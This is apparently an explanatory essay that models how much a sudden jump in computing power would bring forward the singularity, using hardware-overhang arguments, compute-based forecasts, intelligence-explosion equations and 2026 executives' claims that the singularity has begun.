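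When the growth rate of computing power is itself rising, the lead from a sudden jump, measured in years, shrinks over time. A machine in 2026 that was a thousand times more powerful than Kurzweil's 2001 formula predicts would be just over eight years ahead. As the curve approached 10^26, it would be rising a thousandfold in about seven years, so the jump would bring the date it reaches that level forward by about seven years rather than eight.

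Only the part of k that exceeds the improvement the forecast already assumed brings the singularity forward. A sixth paradigm that merely kept computing on Kurzweil's curve, for example, would gain no time.

### From one machine to a large supply

A record set in a laboratory shows what one machine can do, while a forecast depends on how much computing power people can buy. If a fraction f of spending on computers goes to machines that are k times better, and they can do every kind of work, total computing power rises by a factor of

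(1 − f) + f × k

With k at 1,000 and f at 1%, the total rises about elevenfold, which gains six years on the 49% trend. With f at 0.1% it only doubles, for a gain of 21 months, and with f at 0.01% the gain is three months. (A single company that bought all the machines for one project would do much better than this average.)

Even AI chips already on sale can spread at very different speeds. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, yet it accounted for under 3% of the spending Epoch tracked in the last quarter of 2025. Part of that advantage arises because Epoch counts what Google pays its suppliers but what Nvidia charges its customers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread much faster, rising from a fifth of spending in late 2024 to three-fifths two quarters later. They had two advantages that a quantum or optical computer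 would lack. They suited programs that customers already had, and Nvidia's manufacturer could make them on much the same production process as the previous generation.

Each year spent building factories reduces the gain by a year. If a thousandfold better machine needs five years to reach mass production, and its design stays fixed, ordinary chips become about seven times better in the meantime. This cuts the advantage to about 136-fold, which is worth 12 years instead of 17.

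Electricity sets another limit. If a new chip costs a tenth as much but uses the same energy for each operation, a data centre that already draws all the power its connection allows can do no more work than before. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined power, chip production, data, and delays inside very large computers as possible limits on training. They found power and chip production the tightest, but still thought that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030.

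Memory can limit even an extremely fast processor. A language model normally has to read all its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). If the parameters take up 140 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3.5 terabytes a second, one user can get at most 25 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Serving many users at once lets each reading produce a token for every user, but a processor a thousand times faster with the same memory would still be idle most of the time.

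### When the program is late

So far, we have assumed that the singularity needs only computing power. Suppose that it also needs a suitable program, and happens once both are available. If there would be enough computing power by 2050 and the program would be ready by 2045, a jump worth 17 years would bring the computing power forward to 2033, but the singularity only to 2045. If the program would not be ready until 2060, the jump would not bring the singularity forward at all.

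In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument that several AI researchers had used to predict human-level AI before 2060. It assumes that processing power beyond that of a human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and that the software will probably follow within two decades. Critics usually dispute the assumption about software. In a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) called the evidence that better hardware had improved AI fairly weak. Faster computers had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision. But since 1970 computing power had grown about a billionfold, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence.

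His explanation was that some research has to happen in sequence. Someone has to design an experiment, run it and see the result before choosing the next one, and having ten times as many people looking for rare insights doesn't produce them ten times faster. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten years.

If the software for powerful AI arrives last, computers will have kept improving while researchers looked for it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is ready. Owners could switch those computers to AI, so the first powerful system would soon be one of many. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time.

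Suppose that running a human-level AI would take all of the largest computer available in 2030. If the program exists by then, there will be one such AI, and more can be added only as fast as hardware grows. If the program isn't ready until 2040, chips that improve by 49% a year will be about 54 times better, and the same budget will run 54 copies at once, or perhaps one copy at 54 times the speed. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, likewise expected that if software was the obstacle, as she thought most AI researchers suspected, the first human-level programs might run at far above human speed.

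Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would probably be gradual, at least at first, and a late one sudden. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth. If hardware is limiting progress, then, a sudden advance in computing power brings the singularity forward. If software is the limit, the date stays the same but the overhang grows, making the change more abrupt when it comes. Sandberg considered abruptness dangerous in itself, because societies would be unprepared and competitors would be tempted to neglect safety.

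Modern AI has weakened one step of this argument, which is Sandberg's expectation that the first human-level AI would leave little computing power for further copies if hardware was the limit. Training a language model takes far more computation than running it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, and running the model takes two per parameter for each token it produces. A computer that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore run about 500,000 copies afterwards, each producing ten tokens a second. The real number would be lower, since chips are less efficient at running models than at training them. There could still be a large overhang when the first human-level system is finished, even if hardware is the limit.

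### Forecasts built on computing power

Since 2020, several forecasters have built models that include both hardware and software. The best known is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* by Ajeya Cotra (2020), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, lowered that number each year to allow for better algorithms, and estimated when a project could first afford the training.

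She based her possible computing requirements on quantities in biology. The lowest came from the computation a person's brain performs as they grow up, about 10^24 operations before she adjusted it, and the highest from the computation all animal brains performed during evolution, about 10^41. Her median date was around 2050, but in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

Cotra assumed that chip price-performance would double every two and a half years, that the largest budgets would double every two years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Together these trends close the gap between affordable and required computation by about 1.3 doublings a year, so in her model a thousandfold jump in price-performance, which is about ten doublings, would gain nearly eight years. Once budgets stopped growing, the same jump would gain about twelve. The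 enormous range of estimates for the computation required barely affects these figures, because the years gained depend on the size of the jump and the pace of the trends. It does affect the date from which to subtract them.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, examined how long the transition would last. He estimated that going from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it would take about 10,000 times more effective compute. A thousandfold jump at the start of that transition would leave only a tenfold increase to go, giving governments and companies less time to adapt even if the transition began no earlier. Most of the speed in his model comes from AI doing AI research, a feedback loop that needs separate treatment.

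More recent models rely less on comparisons with the brain. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), investors set their spending on chips and research by the profits they expect from automation, so a jump in price-performance would also change their budgets. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model in December 2025 based on the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete and how that length grows with effective compute.

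Each of these models treats computing power as an input to progress, so a jump in computing power automatically brings the date forward. The models are useful for calculating how large the effect would be if hardware matters as much as assumed, but they cannot show that it does.

### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that the software needed for the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, their argument gives three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

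Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, and the more often they have to extend their theories in complicated ways. They argued that progress towards understanding cognition is "fundamentally slowed" by this brake, which would also slow any attempt to duplicate a brain from scans. They also saw no sign that AI research, which tries to build intelligence from scratch, was improving exponentially.

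A faster computer does little against such a brake. If each new discovery about the brain takes twice as much work as the one before, and computers could do all of that work, a thousandfold increase in computing power would allow about ten more discoveries.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He argued that the brain's design cannot be as complex as Allen supposed, because the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes, and the brain accounts for perhaps half of that. He attributed the brain's enormous number of connections to learning and the repetition of a limited set of patterns. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor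 of about 43,000.

The point about the genome shows that a short description of the brain exists, but not that anyone can read it. A 25-megabyte program in an unknown language that works through the chemistry of a growing embryo could take a very long time to decipher. The planning example is stronger because it shows software improving faster than hardware over 15 years, although it is much easier to make progress on a well-defined mathematical problem than on a theory of intelligence.

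According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil and critics such as Allen disagree mainly about how fast useful understanding grows, and settling the question would take better measures of progress in neuroscience. AI actually advanced by a route that neither side emphasised. Engineers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without a detailed theory of the brain and often without understanding how the finished networks worked. Allen and Greaves were probably right that brain science would not move fast enough, but wrong to think that building AI directly was so unlikely to bring rapid progress.

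### Faster thinking and better thinking

Even a finished program might gain little from a faster computer. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), Toby Walsh adapts Vinge's comparison and writes that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess". He adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training. Walsh doubted only that intelligence would run away exponentially. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and he accepted that faster computers had helped by letting researchers train on more data.

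Walsh also points out that some problems grow faster than any plausible improvement in computers. Suppose a scheduling program has to check every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, such as 50 instead of 40. Walsh concedes that much of AI avoids this by looking for good answers instead of perfect ones, but he thinks there are limits to how good such shortcuts can be.

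In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter argues that extra computing power leads to more intelligent decisions only if the program makes good use of it. Many AI programs give better answers when they have longer to work, and some reach the best possible answer if they have enough time. In realistic learning problems, though, they tend to stop improving before that. The task can also limit how much a program can improve. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is easy to find, and no computer can improve on it. Perfect chess exists in theory but is far beyond any computer, so a faster machine can keep getting closer to it.

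Hutter also considers what happens when a thinker speeds up but its surroundings don't. The thinker can reflect longer on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less new information for every hour of its own thinking. Beyond some point, extra speed would only make it wait longer, by its own clock, for new information. An AI chemist running at a thousand times human speed would wait the equivalent of 2.7 years for the result of a one-day experiment.

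These arguments are convincing for a program that stays the same while its computer improves. They apply less well to machine learning, where developers can use extra computing power to train a new, larger model. Moving from one model to the next is roughly like giving a dog a bigger brain and a thousand times more experience.

### What scaling has bought

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting the next token falls steadily as training compute rises. The error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so a thousandfold increase in compute cuts it by about 29%, provided that the model and its data grow as well.

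Reductions of this kind have brought new abilities, even though a cut of 29% looks small. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. After seeing a few examples in its instructions, it could carry out tasks such as translation and simple arithmetic far better than GPT-2 could. This is strong evidence that more computing power does more than make AI faster, and it is the best reason to think that a jump in hardware would bring more capable AI sooner.

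But a sudden jump in computing power could require more training text than is available. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that a model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. A thousandfold increase in compute would then require about 32 times as much text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, so a model with a thousand times the compute would need about 480 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. Developers could repeat data, generate it with other models, or have the model practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. All of these use computing power, but each needs its own research to work well, which takes time.

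The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, yet GPT-5 did better on most tests. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had found a better return from further training after the main run, especially practice at reasoning through problems, but had not yet had time to combine this with a larger main run. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

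A better method arguably counted for more here than a bigger computer. But Epoch AI also estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went on experiments and other work, not on the final training of models it released. The company therefore probably needed a great deal of hardware to find the method that made a smaller final run sufficient. With a thousand times more computing power, its researchers could have tested many more ideas, though they would still have had to think of them and interpret the results.

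Some software progress may also depend on hardware growth, which affects the last row of the table. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains in software efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but their small experiments accounted for only a small part of those gains. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. If that is right, a jump in hardware would also produce some software progress. If a thousandfold jump made existing algorithms five times more efficient, for example, it would count as a 5,000-fold gain in effective compute, worth 3.1 years instead of 2.6.

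## Checking whether faster computers can start or shorten a self-accelerating process

Under the shift rule, progress continues at the same rate after a jump in computing power. That assumption fails if AI systems do the research that improves AI, because a better computer then speeds up the research too. Computer scientists and economists have modelled this feedback since the 1980s. One can use their equations to work out whether a new machine could start a self-accelerating process that would not otherwise happen, and how much it would shorten one already under way.

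### Machines that design faster machines

In Solomonoff's 1985 example, the computers need two years of their own working time for each doubling of their speed, and the series of doublings ends after four years. If a new machine made them ten times faster at the outset, each doubling would take a tenth as long, so the first would take ten weeks and the whole series less than five months.

Ord recounts how Hans Moravec, in papers from 1999 and 2003, worked out how quickly the machines must improve for such a series to finish in a finite time. Suppose each generation needs two years of its own working time to design the next. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the rounds take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on. The total grows without limit, though slowly, since the first hundred rounds take about ten years.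 If the speeds rise as squares instead (4, 9 and 16 times), all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. Speed therefore has to grow a little faster than linearly from one generation to the next, but it doesn't have to grow exponentially.

In both models, making computers faster never gets harder. Ord points out that in practice, keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more researchers and money, and that each new generation of chips takes time to manufacture.

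### When ideas get harder to find

Most current models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, the symbols have these meanings:

- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
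- **λ** (lambda) measures the returns to research labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For a team of fixed size, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β, so if β is 1 the growth rate halves.

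With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is always slower than exponential, because β is positive. Ord then supposes that AI systems do all the research, a case he takes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The amount of AI labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

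dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now supplies more researchers but also leaves them with harder problems. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). The additional researchers add λ to the exponent of A and the harder problems subtract β, so the outcome depends on whether λ or β is larger.

| Case | Example | Growth rate each time A doubles | Type of growth |
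|---|---|---|---|
| λ less than β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 | Falls by 29% | Slower than exponential |
| λ equal to β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | Stays the same | Exponential |
| λ greater than β | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Hyperbolic |

Solomonoff's example corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so that every doubling of speed also doubles the growth rate.

Ord notes that this equation describes an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence, in which the AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no cleverer. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make today's kinds of AI good at everything, because they learn best on tasks where a computer can score their answers.

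### What a jump in computing power changes

Suppose a new machine multiplies C by k, the speed-up factor for the work of running AI researchers. The right-hand side of the equation then becomes k^λ times as large at every value of A, so efficiency passes through the same values k^λ times as fast. The exponent on A is still 1+λ−β, which does not depend on C, so a faster computer cannot turn a process that fizzles out into an explosive one.

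A jump in computing power can make a slowing process look explosive for a while. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and efficiency is initially growing at 100% a year, it takes 18 years to rise a hundredfold, by which time the growth rate has fallen to 10%. A tenfold jump in computing power at the start raises the initial growth rate to 316% and shortens the 18 years to 5.7, but the growth rate still falls to a tenth of its starting value. Someone who measured only the first few months after the jump would see progress triple in speed and might reasonably think that an explosion had begun.

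If λ is greater than β, the process is explosive, and the time left until A reaches infinity is

T = 1 / [(λ−β) × δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)]

Multiplying C by k multiplies T by k^(−λ). The table gives the fraction of the remaining time that is left after the jump.

| Returns to research labour | k = 1.05 | k = 1.3 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| λ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
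| λ = 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.00006 |

The 1.40 figure is the central estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues use it in an example where efficiency at first doubles every four and a half months and reaches infinity in just under 17 months. A tenfold jump would cut that wait to about three weeks. With a λ of 0.5 and the same original wait, the jump would leave five months. A machine that speeds up only 5% of the work, with a k of 1.05, would shorten the wait by between 12 days and about a month.

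In a self-accelerating process, a jump in computing power of a given size removes a fixed share of the wait, so it saves more time the further away the explosion is. On an exponential trend, the same jump would save a fixed number of years however distant the goal. By the same rule, shrinking the AI workforce lengthens the wait. Li and colleagues consider a company moving part of its AI workforce to other tasks, such as safety research. With λ at 1.40, moving half of it would make the wait 2.6 times as long.

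Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. A small improvement in AI makes later research more productive, but it also uses up an idea and leaves harder ones. The reproduction number is the gain divided by the loss, counting only the gain that survives testing and gets into the next system. Improvements build on one another if the number is above 1, and their effects die away if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, extra computing power speeds up the gain and the loss equally, so the reproduction number does not change.

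Sharing between companies can change the reproduction number, however. Suppose that in each of two companies, an improvement has a reproduction number of 0.7 within the company and adds another 0.4 through what the other company learns. Neither company could sustain an explosion alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An explosion could therefore begin because companies copied each other more closely, even in a year when computers hardly improved.

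### Could a faster computer start the process?

Ord's equation applies only once AI systems do the research. Before that, a jump in computing power might help developers train the first system that can replace human researchers, and the shift rule gives a rough idea of how much sooner it would arrive. When that system takes over, the feedback begins and the exponent on A rises from 1−β to 1+λ−β. Making that system arrive sooner is the most plausible way for a faster computer to start an explosion, but an explosion would follow only if λ exceeded β.

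The equation also assumes that λ and β are constant. If AI systems became better at choosing ideas as they became more capable, extra computing power could raise the exponent indirectly by making them more capable. So the claim that computing power cannot turn a fizzling process into an explosive one holds only while the exponents stay constant.

For the same reason, the fractions in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume full automation, fixed exponents and a machine that every AI researcher can use from the first day. They also depend heavily on the value of λ, which the experts disagree about. Ord takes it to be at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. The estimate of 1.40 implies that doubling the research workforce would produce 2.6 times as much progress.

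Even if someone knew λ exactly, the date could still be very uncertain. Li and colleagues modeled improvements as arriving at random instead of continuously. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1%, there is a 90% chance that the model reaches infinity 15.5 to 17.9 months after the start. If each one doubles efficiency, the 90% range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. With λ at 0.5, a k of 1.3 shortens the wait by 12%, which is too little to distinguish from random variation of that size.

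### Generation time

In the equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. But AI progress comes in rounds, because developers have to design, train, test and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that most models leave it out.

He proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold. The generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, and the gains from those rounds have to add up without limit. Bigger gains cannot compensate for a generation time that stays fixed. Suppose each round takes a year and squares capability, from 10 to 100 to 10,000. Capability grows very quickly, but it is still finite in any given year. If each round instead took half as long as the one before, even a small fixed gain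 per round would take capability to infinity in a finite time.

Li and colleagues get a matching result by adding a delay to the equation, so that better software adds to the research workforce only after a fixed time. With any delay, however short, efficiency cannot become infinite by a finite date. With a delay of three months and Chan and colleagues' estimates, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement becomes a millionfold one in 6.4 months and a trillionfold one in 13. This is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing but much faster.

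The long-run pace in this model depends only on the delay and the ratio of λ to β, so a jump in computing power gives the process a head start without changing that pace. Burtsev finds a similar limit. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however much computing power is available.

A faster computer could shorten the cycle, but only the part spent computing. Suppose a cycle takes six months, half for training and half for design, testing and release. A computer ten times faster would cut the cycle to 3.3 months, and one a thousand times faster would cut it to just over three. Developers might instead keep the training time the same and train a much larger model.

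Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips would take decades. He therefore expects progress in an explosion to accelerate while AI takes over the research and generations get shorter, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can get no shorter, and finally level off. One limit he lists is the hardware paradigm, since even a perfect silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. A new kind of computer could raise that limit even if it did nothing to start the explosion.

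This is a strong argument against a literal infinity, but progress could still be very fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no acceleration after that, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Are researchers or experiments the bottleneck?

A self-accelerating process may not need a new computer. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that once AI can do all AI research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They argue that better software alone might then keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The two main obstacles they consider are the months it takes to train each new system and the computing power that experiments need.

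The need for experiments is the more disputed of the two. Researchers cannot find out whether most ideas work without testing them on computers. According to a figure cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and its staff already have more than 100 ideas worth testing, ten times as many researchers might choose better experiments, but they could not run more.

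In the extreme case where progress depends only on the number of experiments, better software doesn't add to the research input, so the exponent on A drops back to 1−β and the process fizzles out whatever λ is. A faster computer would still help, because running k times as many experiments would make progress k^λ times as fast. So if critics of a software explosion are right that experiments are the bottleneck, better hardware matters more to the pace of AI than it does in Eth and Davidson's scenario. But each further acceleration would then require an even faster computer.

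Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, it may also halve the amount needed for a test, so the same chips can run twice as many tests. The number of experiments then grows with A, and the exponent returns to 1+λ−β. They support this with the long record of improvement in training efficiency, which rose 44-fold for image recognition between 2012 and 2019.

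The weak point in this reply is that researchers may have to test ideas at close to full size, so experiments might grow if models keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage increases with scale suggests that small tests would miss some of the best ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for direct evidence in 2025. They used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how easily one could replace the other, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

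AI could also speed up one part of the work and then stall on the rest. By Amdahl's law, if two training procedures use equal amounts of compute, making one of them a hundred times more efficient would only about halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They think AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a program run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. A shortage of good training data could also end a spurt.

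Money can relieve some of these shortages. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which more capable AI raises output and part of the extra income pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in their simulation as long as tasks are automated fast enough. Ord's objection about generation time applies here too, so the six years are better understood as the time until growth becomes extremely fast, not infinite. Cheaper computers would let each round of income buy more research, but in a model with constant exponents this again changes only the loop's speed, not whether it is explosive.

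### How large are the returns to research?

Whether λ exceeds β can be estimated from past growth. If software efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, λ/β equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both have been tripling every year, the ratio is 1. If efficiency has grown faster than effort, the ratio is above 1, and full automation would lead to explosive growth.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between two estimates. Ho and colleagues' eight months for training leaves out later refinements of the model, while a figure of about four months for running the models includes savings from cheaper hardware. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Chan and colleagues, whose work builds partly on estimates by Anson Ho and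 Parker Whitfill, put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a ratio of 1.39. This is not far above the threshold of 1, which the ratio would fall to if β were 39% higher.

Cunningham and colleagues use a ratio of 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Under full automation, that would put AI exactly on the border between fizzling and exploding. Their main calculation covers present conditions, in which AI does only part of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and estimate how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. A self-sustaining acceleration requires an increase of at least 15% per point. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs by themselves).

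Tripling software efficiency raises the index by about seven points. At the threshold, each point adds 15% to research productivity, so seven points triple it, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the old rate as ideas get harder to find. If each point adds only 9%, productivity rises about 1.9-fold, and progress would slow down without more people or computers.

These figures depend on an uncertain measure of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The estimates differ partly because some cover only the main training run and others include later refinements. The table repeats their calculation for several of these estimates, keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year.

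| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied λ/β | Gain per index point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, since companies now devote far more computing power to AI coding agents, and that would raise the threshold again. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are hard to interpret. Two of the paper's researchers, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, call the calibration "very loose". They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but they find overwhelming evidence for none of them and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

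Better measurements might not settle the question either. Ord shows that outside the simplest equations, measuring returns over a limited range cannot prove or rule out an explosion, because returns may rise or fall later. He would still count high returns as some evidence for an explosion, but a small measurement error can reverse the conclusion when returns are near the threshold.

Past growth rates can't show how much a new computer would speed up the process, because that depends on λ and past growth rates reveal only the ratio of λ to β. For example, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 give the same ratio as λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505. Full automation would be explosive in both cases, but a tenfold jump in computing power would cut the remaining time to 4% of what it was in the first case and 20% in the second.

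Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what such a jump would do today. Ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points to the index. At 9% a point, that would make AI research nearly four times as productive, provided that developers had enough data and could use the new machine for ordinary training. If the return stayed at 9%, the gain would be large but would not sustain itself. But the researchers see ample evidence that the return has been increasing. If it is increasing because AI systems are becoming more capable, and not just because companies are learning to use them, a large enough jump in computing power could push the return past the threshold.

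## Testing the claim that the singularity has already begun

If AI research is already accelerating itself, nobody needs a new kind of computer to start the process, and faster machines could only shorten it. Several technology executives said in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Few said whose definition they were using, so the best way to judge the claim is by the reasons they gave.

### Who has said so, and why

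Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an early version of the claim. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also predicted that AI systems would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and robots doing physical work would be common by 2027.

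In July 2026 Sam Altman told the podcast Relentless that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch without taking it very seriously. He cited no measurement. The Indian Express adds that he described AI as advancing along an exponential curve, with no single turning point. An exponential curve means fast but steady progress, so this is a weaker claim than saying that a runaway process has begun.

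Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) warns readers not to take the remark as confirmation that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reports that Altman said on another podcast at about the same time that AGI was very close. Chalmers's intelligence explosion starts from human-level AI, so by that definition Altman's remarks put the start of the singularity before the AI that would cause it.

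Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". He repeated the claim on 22 November in a post announcing that superintelligence had arrived, but did not say which system he considered superintelligent. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, an announcement two days earlier by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge prompted the post. Alpöge said that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed.

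Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. In May he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", by which he seems to have meant that it was close but had not yet arrived. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports that Hassabis thought AI could have a hundred times the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, gave the most precise date. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes their August letter to investors, which says that the world "had entered the singularity" as of 1 January and that Stripe had "since been operating on that basis". The brothers conceded that the term was fuzzy and perhaps overworked. Their evidence was that customers were founding more companies and that the new companies were growing faster.

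Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest argument for the claim in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) uses Vinge's definition and lists what AI had done during the year. AI systems had proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and were increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment by themselves. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

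Clark is more cautious in his details than in his conclusion. He calls these results "the first signs" that AI may be capable of frontier science, and he expects science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. So he thinks the singularity began in 2026 but that most of the acceleration is still to come.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Clark all help run companies that develop AI, which is a good reason to check their evidence. Clark acknowledges that he is both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it.

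### No new kind of computer

In the words quoted from them, these executives point to what AI systems now do on ordinary chips. None mentions quantum computers or any other new kind of computing. Commentators make that link, such as gcoleman86 in the blog post *Sam Altman Declares the Singularity Is Here and OpenAI Leads the Charge*. The post adds that hybrid quantum systems could speed up AI training by orders of magnitude by the end of the decade, but gives no source.

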